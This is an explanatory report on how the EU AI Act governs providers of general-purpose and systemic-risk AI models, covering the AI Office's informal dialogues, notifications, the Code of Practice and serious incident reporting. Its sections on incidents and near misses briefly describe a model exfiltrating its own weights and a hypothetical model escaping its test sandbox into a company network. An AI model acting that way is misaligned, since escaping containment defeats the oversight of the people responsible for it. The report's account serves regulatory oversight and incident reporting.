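# Informal cooperation and proactive reporting between the EU AI Office and developers of systemic-risk AI models

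## Who supervises the most advanced AI models in the EU, and under what rules?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most of these systems. Chapter V covers the large models on which companies build such products. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter, and it does so through its AI Office.

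Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of these models, test the models, require safety measures and impose fines. The AI Office also deals with developers informally, outside the Act's procedures, and expects them to send certain information unprompted. How these informal dealings work and their legal basis depend on a few definitions, dates and types of document.

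### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and is suitable for building into many different products. Because significant generality can't be measured directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is about the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if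 it turns out to be broadly capable.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. The company can be based anywhere, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an app. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU, so a company could be a provider even if no customer uses its model directly. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training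 compute.

In its guidelines, the European Commission takes a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, and the duty to assess systemic risks applies throughout. This reading is slightly at odds with the Act's definition, which excludes models in research or prototyping before they reach the market, but the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) do refer to measures along the entire lifecycle. The Commission's reading gives a supervisor reason to take an interest in a model months before anyone can buy access to it.

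The Act places extra duties on developers of a smaller group of models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission has found it equivalent. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission declines in its guidelines to set a fixed level. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the harms of concern range from incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials to cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control.

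One of the two ways a model can enter this group under *Article 51* of the Act (European Commission online edition) is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. Under *Article 52* (same edition), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. Because developers allocate compute in advance, this can become clear before training begins. The provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must show this, and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because it reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing.

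The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Designation can therefore cover dangerous models that stay below 10^25 FLOP. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

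The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a binding measure that adjusts details of a law. The threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

### What the law requires of providers

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
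- give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rightholders who have opted out of the mining of their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training;
- cooperate as necessary with the Commission and national authorities when they exercise their powers under the Act.

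Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. As the European Commission paraphrases them, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
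- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Most of these duties concern what a provider does and require it to tell its supervisor little. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and submit the Article 52 notification without being asked, but they have to supply the technical documentation only on request.

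### The AI Office, the Commission and the calendar

The AI Office is part of the Commission and is not a separate legal entity. The Act gives the Commission exclusive competence over providers of general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office carries out the supervision. In practice, providers correspond with the AI Office's technical staff, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as ordering a provider to open a model for testing or imposing a fine. National authorities that need a provider's documentation can ask the AI Office to request it for them. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began, provides outside advice, as does Lead Scientific Adviser Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

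Three dates govern the whole regime, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the guidelines proper, sets them out:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties began to apply to providers placing new models on the market.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

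For a year, providers of new models had binding duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. Most of the informal practice developed during that period. Two models from the same company can also currently fall under different rules, depending on when each first reached the EU market.

A late change to the Act has caused some confusion about these dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to start. It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment, had been due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for those that are safety components of regulated products, which already had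 a later date, will now apply from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus amends the articles of the Act that contain the application dates, delaying the high-risk rules but leaving the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told its clients in August 2026 that the delay did not affect the start of enforcement against model providers.

### Which texts bind whom

At least five kinds of text cover the AI Office's dealings with developers. They often use similar language ("providers should", "providers are expected to") but differ greatly in legal force. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

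| Text | Who made it | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Providers, the Commission and national authorities |
| Implementing regulation (July 2026) | Commission, under powers in the AI Act | The Commission and providers, in the procedures it covers |
| Code of Practice (July 2025) | Independent experts; the Commission and member states confirmed it as adequate | Nobody by force of law; signatories commit themselves voluntarily |
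| Guidelines (July 2025) | Commission | No provider |
| Web pages and FAQs | Commission staff | Nobody |

An implementing regulation sets out procedures where the parent law tells the Commission to do so. It is binding but cannot go beyond the law it implements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is based on two provisions of the AI Act. It covers how the Commission evaluates models, including with the help of outside experts, and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. Its stated subjects do not include informal exchanges.

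The Code of Practice is voluntary and does not bind companies that have not signed it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code ranks above the guidelines because the Act itself gives it a role. Under Article 53, providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and those who do not must show that they comply by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. A European harmonised standard has a stronger effect, since following one creates a legal presumption that the provider conforms to the Act. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no such presumption. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code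 is adequate and publishes the result.

The guidelines have no comparable role in proving compliance. In them, the European Commission acknowledges that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it says it will base its enforcement on them. Providers may interpret the Act differently, but they know in advance how the Commission, which can fine them, interprets it.

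Whether an article of the AI Act supports a demand is a better test of its force than the label of the document that contains it. The template for the public summary of training content looks like an administrative form, yet providers must use it because Article 53 requires a summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office". A fair amount of the argument over informal cooperation is about whether a given demand has that kind of support.

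Web pages and FAQs have the least legal weight. They can be very informative about what the AI Office thinks and plans, and are sometimes the only public source for it. But legislators don't vote on them, and providers don't break the law by departing from them. The Commission notes on its AI Act website that the article summaries there are not legally binding.

By August 2026 the Commission could fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the market. The AI Office has described how it means to use these powers in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an FAQ, which is the kind of document with the least legal force. There it calls "technical compliance dialogues", its name for informal working exchanges with providers,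 "a first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient. The AI Office adds that in one important way nothing would change in August, except that the dialogues might intensify.

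## What does the AI Office expect of developers beyond formal procedures?

The AI Act has no article on technical compliance dialogues. Paragraph 102 of the guidelines is the closest thing to an official account of what the AI Office wants from developers outside the Act's procedures. In the first of its four sentences, the European Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". In the other three, the Commission asks providers to cooperate informally while they train a model, to report proactively, and to engage with the AI Office if there are formal proceedings. The paragraph is in the enforcement chapter, shortly before the list of the Commission's powers.

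The same chapter contains several more requests of this kind, and the web page accompanying the guidelines adds one. The table lists them using the Commission's own verbs.

| Request | Who it concerns | When | Verb | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate informally with the AI Office | All providers, "in particular" those of systemic-risk models | During training | "encourages" | Guidelines, para. 102 |
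| Collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff | Providers of models that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025 | No stage given | "expected" | Web page |
| Report proactively | Providers of systemic-risk models, whether or not they follow the Code of Practice | No stage given | "expects" | Guidelines, para. 102 |
| Collaborate and engage actively in formal proceedings | All providers | "Later stages" of proceedings | "expects" | Guidelines, para. 102 |
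| Contact the AI Office to check that they are taking the right steps | Providers of models that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025 | Immediately | "invites" | Guidelines, para. 112 |
| Explain how and when they will comply | Providers that had trained, were training or planned to train a model on 2 August 2025 and foresaw difficulties | No deadline | "should" | Guidelines, para. 113 |
| Notify the Commission of the model and cooperate towards full compliance | Providers that had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 | Notification within two weeks of that date | "expected" | Guidelines, para. 115 |
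| Report their compliance measures | Providers that do not follow the Code | No deadline | "will have to" | Guidelines, para. 95 |
| Explain why those measures are enough, for instance with a gap analysis | Providers that do not follow the Code | No deadline | "expected" | Guidelines, para. 95 |

The Commission uses "expected" for both legal duties and non-binding wishes, so a developer can't tell from the word alone which is meant. In paragraph 115 it refers to a notification that Article 52 of the Act requires, while in paragraph 95 it refers to a gap analysis that no article mentions. The Commission is more careful on the web page, where it says providers are "expected to informally collaborate" but those with systemic-risk models are "legally obliged" to notify.

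### Cooperation during training

The Commission "encourages" contact during training, the earliest stage, and this is the mildest verb in paragraph 102. It wants this contact to make compliance easier and to ensure "timely market placement". The second reason offers developers a benefit. The Act does not require them to obtain approval before releasing a model, so the Commission presumably means that early contact prevents late surprises, such as a disagreement over risk assessment a week before launch. Paragraph 102 does not specify what cooperation involves, including which topics to discuss or how often to be in contact.

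The European Commission has published this request in three versions. An FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, repeats the encouragement but limits it to systemic-risk models. The web page replaces "encourages" with "expected", includes every provider whose model is new to the market, and drops the reference to training.

Suppose a company is training a text model with 10^24 FLOP, enough to count as general-purpose but well below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the guidelines, the AI Office encourages the company to get in touch, though this encouragement is directed more at other companies. The Service Desk answer does not apply to the company. According to the web page, the AI Office expects the company to collaborate once the model is on the market.

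The guidelines are better evidence of the Commission's position than the web page. The Commission consulted the public on them for a month in spring 2025, presented an earlier version to the member states and formally approved the content. The web page is a summary, and its firmer wording may just be loose drafting, but it is the text a small company is most likely to read.

Unlike the guidelines, the web page concerns only models that reached the market after 2 August 2025. The European Commission explains in the Service Desk FAQ that it treats all versions the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, regardless of their names. A version released today can therefore belong to a model from before August 2025, which the page does not cover and whose provider has until August 2027 to comply.

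### Reporting and formal proceedings

Proactive reporting means sending the AI Office information that it has not specifically requested. The Commission "expects" this only of providers of systemic-risk models. It adds that the reporting can form part of a provider's commitments under a code of practice or part of its alternative means of showing compliance. A company that declines to sign the Code is therefore still expected to report, and has to work out for itself what an equivalent report would look like. In paragraph 103, the Commission also notes that proactive reporting does not change the legal duty to report serious incidents.

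In the Service Desk FAQ, the Commission calls proactive reporting "particularly important" in the first year, when it planned to concentrate on working-level technical exchanges. This implies that the reporting remains important afterwards.

The third request in paragraph 102 concerns "the later stages of potential formal proceedings". The Commission's example is the structured dialogue named in the Act. This example is slightly odd, because the Act allows the AI Office to open such a dialogue before it uses certain formal powers. "Later" probably means later than the informal contacts during training, rather than late in a proceeding. On that reading, the paragraph covers the period from the training run through regular reporting to a possible dispute, and the Commission wants the developer's active help throughout. This request is the closest of the three to existing law, since Article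 53 already requires providers to cooperate as necessary when the Commission exercises its powers.

### The first year

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025 and the guidelines eight days later. This gave developers about three weeks to study the Code before their duties began, and the Commission accepted that some would not be ready.

In paragraphs 112 to 115, the European Commission asks providers to be candid. It acknowledges that providers of new models "may need time" to adapt their procedures and invites them to contact the AI Office at once. Those that expect difficulties should say how and when they will comply. The Commission promises "particular consideration" to companies that have never placed a systemic-risk model on the market, so that they can release their first one on time. When it enforces the rules, it will also take into account that few outside organisations can yet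 evaluate such models and that their methods may be inconsistent. The AI Office may develop a common approach for these evaluators if necessary.

The leniency a company could expect after admitting a problem depended partly on whether it had signed the Code. In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office would assume good faith and would "not necessarily" regard signatories as having broken their commitments if they were slow to implement some of them, giving security measures as an example of something that takes time. A separate Commission Q&A on the Code went further, saying that the AI Office would not treat such signatories as in breach of the Code and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Service Desk FAQ is worded more loosely and could cover any provider that was trying to meet the Code's commitments. Paragraphs 112 to 115 promise support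 to everybody but contain no comparable assurance for a company outside the Code that reported its own shortcomings.

The Commission's patience during the first year had limits. In paragraph 115, it says that the duties applied even while it could not enforce them. From the start, it could also designate systemic-risk models and reject providers' arguments under Article 52. For everything else, the patience was to end with the first year, after which the Commission says it will fine providers that are not fully compliant.

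### Dialogue as the first tool

The informal exchanges continued after the first year. In its 2026 FAQ on the enforcement powers, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as mainly concerning the most advanced models. It says that since 2025 the AI Office has received information from the providers of these models and held dialogues to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks.

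The AI Office uses these dialogues to assess compliance, but also to clarify questions and support the provider's efforts. A developer that asks for advice on a weak safeguard therefore also reveals the weakness to its supervisor.

The phrase "a first tool of choice" does not guarantee that dialogue will always come first. The FAQ also does not define when dialogue is "not sufficient" and the AI Office may turn to its formal powers. That could mean that a company refuses to talk, talks too slowly, or talks willingly but disagrees about the law. An outside summary, CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, describes the exchanges as voluntary discussions, which is a fair reading, though the Commission does not use the word "voluntary" in this answer. Just before enforcement began, a Commission official told the journalist Joana Soares that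 the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The first formal requests for information, which demand documents or answers under Article 91, followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

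That set fits the FAQ well, because the AI Office turned to a formal power where there was no dialogue. The other set fits less clearly, because the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, the kind of companies for which the AI Office had set up the dialogues. It dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Perhaps the dialogues had left gaps on those subjects, or perhaps the AI Office sees no contradiction in talking to a company and sending it a formal request in the same month. Either way, "first tool" seems to describe the AI Office's usual practice, and a developer can't count on the AI Office to finish a dialogue before using its formal powers.

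The requests also suggest that the AI Office's expectations have changed. In 2025 it asked developers to come forward with their difficulties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, remembers supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", but he reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now assumes providers have used the time to prepare. In his view, they should already have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

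### Signatories and everyone else

In paragraphs 94 to 96 of the guidelines, the Commission describes different treatment for providers that follow the Code and those that don't.

If a provider follows the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the provider keeps its commitments. The Commission says that such providers will enjoy "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. When setting a fine, it may count the commitments a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor. It does not specify the size of the reduction, which depends on the circumstances of the case.

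The Commission wants providers that don't adhere to the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain why these satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the models' lifecycle. The Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to their models.

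This makes sense as far as information goes, since a signatory's regular reports answer many questions that the AI Office would otherwise have to ask. But the gap analysis also means that companies are measured against a Code they chose not to sign. The European Commission says in its Q&A that the Code "does not impose obligations", which is formally correct. In practice, a company that rejects the Code and follows the Commission's suggestion still has to go through it measure by measure and explain each departure. The Commission offers the gap analysis as an example, so another kind of explanation might be acceptable, but it has not described one. The law firm Bristows found the passage about extra requests somewhat ominous and took it to mean that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth".

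The Commission's wording varies between texts, as it does on informal cooperation. In the guidelines it "expects" providers outside the Code to demonstrate compliance by other means, while in its FAQ on signing it writes that they "must". The FAQ is closer to the Act, which requires these providers to show alternative adequate means. The texts also differ on what to report. Paragraph 95 concerns measures that a company has already implemented, but on its web page the Commission asks for reports on how companies outside the Code "intend to comply". It wants these reports submitted through EU SEND, the secure platform that providers must also use for notifications and serious incident reports.

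The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a provider can sign some and not others. A provider that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the Code to show compliance with the duties that chapter covers. According to Soares, Microsoft has signed the Code, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. X can therefore rely on the Code for its duties on systemic risk but needs another way to show compliance on copyright and documentation. Meta needs another way to show compliance with all its duties under the rules for general-purpose models. A provider can sign or withdraw at any time.

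The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which most signatories of the Code have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how it interprets particular measures in the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report, says the Office told members that data on how people use a model can be used to monitor it after release and to assess systemic risks. The AI Office published an account of the meeting on 3 August, so outsiders can learn its interpretation about two weeks late but can't question it at the meeting.

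### Whether the guidelines have changed

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still appear to be in their original version. The official download page shows a publication date of 18 July 2025 and no later edition.

*EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and to 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are much more likely to be errors than signs of a revision that the Commission left off its own download page. The bulletin describes the content of the 2025 text, including the threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the exemption for open-source models, and its second date fell on a Saturday, exactly one year after the real one.

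The European Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when practical experience, enforcement or Court of Justice rulings make it necessary, and that it may amend or withdraw them. Some of the text is already out of date. Paragraph 113 concerns companies that had plans for a model on 2 August 2025, and the two-week deadline in paragraph 115 passed that same month. Paragraph 102 has no end date, so its encouragement to cooperate informally still applies to a developer that starts a training run today.

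## What do developers report, when, and which reports are required by law?

The AI Office expects proactive reporting under paragraph 102 of the guidelines, but this reporting has no form or deadline of its own. The accompanying web page lists five documents that the European Commission wants developers to submit through EU SEND, apart from requests to reassess a designation. The AI Act requires two of these, two come from the Code of Practice, and the fifth is based mainly on the guidelines.

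| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows that it will | Without delay, at most two weeks | AI Act, Article 52 |
| Serious incident report | The provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | Without undue delay; for signatories, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c); the numbers of days come from the Code |
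| Safety and Security Framework | The company approves the Framework or an update | Five business days after approval | Code, Measure 1.4 |
| Model Report | Release of the model, and later changes that affect its risks | By the day of release; updates within five business days of approval | Code, Measure 7.7 |
| Account of the provider's own measures | The provider does not follow the Code | None | Guidelines, para. 95, building on the Act's demand for "alternative adequate means" |

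Developers send all of these without waiting for the AI Office to ask, including signatories' full accounts of how dangerous they think their models are. They send technical documentation, such as a model's exact number of parameters, only on request. Under the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary.

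### Notification

Developers reserve compute in advance, so the two-week period for notifying a model will often begin before training does. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports starting the notification period this early. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life, since later training can push the total over the threshold.

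The notification can be short, and most of the effort goes into estimating the compute. The Commission wants the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, with an explanation of how the provider calculated it. As a general rule, the provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety evaluations, adversarial testing and generating synthetic data that anyone can access. A provider near the threshold could fall above or below it depending on how much synthetic data it used.

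A provider that wants to argue that its model is not among the most advanced must do so in the notification, which makes the notification much longer. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. It "strongly" advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, training techniques and the tools it is expected to use. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets the provider respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

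The extra duties for systemic-risk models apply from the moment a model qualifies, whether or not the European Commission knows about it. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, Article 52 allows the Commission to designate the model after discovering it some other way. According to the guidelines, the Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so outsiders may learn that a model is on the list even though the notification stays confidential.

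### The Framework and the Model Report

The other routine reports come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its full text on an unofficial website. Zacherl was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it.

The Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company. In it, the signatory describes how it assesses and limits systemic risks, when it runs lighter tests during development, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. It must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. For most risks, the signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. The Signatory Taskforce discussed these forecasts at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses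 AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The company must approve its Framework (its risk policy) within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to let the AI Office read the unredacted text, and the same deadline applies to updates. Because the four weeks run from the notification, the AI Office can read the Framework while the model is still in training. After release, the company reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something has seriously undermined it.

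The Model Report covers a single model (or several, if they are hard to understand separately) and goes into far more detail. The signatory has to:

- justify why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and state under what conditions that justification would fail;
- supply all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
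- describe its safeguards, including their limitations, and its protection against theft;
- attach available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it used none;
- outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

The random samples let the AI Office check whether the company has interpreted a score correctly. Measure 7.5 covers changes in the risk landscape beyond the model itself, such as a new way of improving capabilities or a model whose written reasoning is harder for humans to follow. This information is among the most commercially sensitive in the industry, and Articles 52 to 55 do not require developers to provide it without being asked.

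Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It can launch without waiting for the AI Office's response or approval, and the AI Office may first see the report on launch day.

A signatory can also delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and the information on the wider risk landscape, but the evaluation results can arrive three weeks after the public has started using the model. The informal relationship can therefore affect the deadline, because a company that the AI Office distrusts can lose the extra three weeks.

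After release, the signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, such as further training or access to new tools, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an established reference model. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

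Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not require them to report on this before release. A signatory that sends its Model Report late therefore breaks a voluntary commitment but does not automatically breach the Act, though the delay weakens its evidence of compliance.

### Serious incidents

The Act requires developers to report incidents but leaves most of the detail open. Article 55(1)(c), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

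It is also not obvious what a serious incident is. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* concerns an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, whereas Article 55 concerns models. An incident counts if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
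- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators did not fix the mismatch in the July 2026 amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the definition. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covered only high-risk AI systems and left out incidents under Article 55.

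In paragraph 103 of the guidelines, the European Commission applies the same harms to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Its examples are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model, also called weights), including "self-exfiltration", where the model itself gets them out. Such a breach counts even if it has not yet hurt anybody because, according to the Commission, it may affect the provider's duties to mitigate systemic risks and to secure the model.

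It is hard to object to applying the four harms to models, because the duty would otherwise have no content. Adding cybersecurity is a bolder step, because under the Act's definition an incident has to lead to some harm, and stolen weights may do so much later or never. A company could argue that legislators wrote a separate security duty into Article 55 and attached no reporting duty to it. The Commission could reply that its supervision would have little point if a developer could lose control of a dangerous model and not report it. The Commission has the better argument about the Act's purpose but the weaker one about its wording, and only the Court of Justice can settle which prevails.

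For signatories this matters less, because Commitment 9 of the Code covers cybersecurity breaches explicitly. It also sets deadlines for the initial report:

| The model's involvement led to | Days to report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

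The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory needs only to suspect that a causal link is reasonably likely. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. A company has twice as long to report a death as a theft, presumably because the damage from a theft can still spread, and because it can take a while to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

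A signatory has to look for incidents, and can't avoid the reporting deadlines by failing to do so. It has to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easy for users and downstream companies to report incidents to it or to the authorities.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know. Until the incident is resolved, it sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, and adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model.

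An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to address the related systemic risks. This gives the company considerable control over when the 60 days begin, although it must send monthly updates until then. It may combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the earliest one. It must keep its records for at least five years.

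#### The template and the question of blame

The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The stated aim was consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code, so developers who haven't signed the Code still answer its questions if they use the template. Article 55 doesn't mention a template, whereas Article 53 does for the summary of training content, so a provider could presumably report in another form.

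The template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, although the whole system depends on that sequence.

Under the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal compares this to data protection law, where notifying the authorities of a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it is not sure that the principle will hold in practice. The Code's statement offers no immunity for the contents of a report, and the root cause analysis must cover any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

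### Near misses and internal testing

Suppose a model in an internal test breaks out of its isolated environment and reaches the company's network. Engineers notice and shut it down, no weights leave the company, and nobody is hurt. It's unclear whether the company has to tell the AI Office, because the incident may not be reportable and the Act may not yet apply to the model.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The Act doesn't require providers to report near misses, because its definition of a serious incident depends on an actual result. Paragraph 103 of the guidelines extends that definition to actual breaches but not to near misses.

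Signatories still have to take near misses into account, and the AI Office may learn about them indirectly. A near miss can require an early review of the Framework. If it seriously undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The report on a later incident should also include data on near misses that seem connected to it. If the company decides that its case still holds after a near miss, it does not have to report the near miss.

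The line between a near miss and a breach can also be unclear. In the glossary that Zacherl reproduces, exfiltration means "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised person. On a literal reading, a model that accesses its own stored weights has exfiltrated them even if it copies nothing. The company in the example would then have to check what its model accessed on the network, and whether any breach was serious, before calling the event a near miss.

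Taken literally, the Act does not require developers to report lab incidents while a model is unreleased. Under Article 2(8), in the text published by Osborne Clarke, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception.

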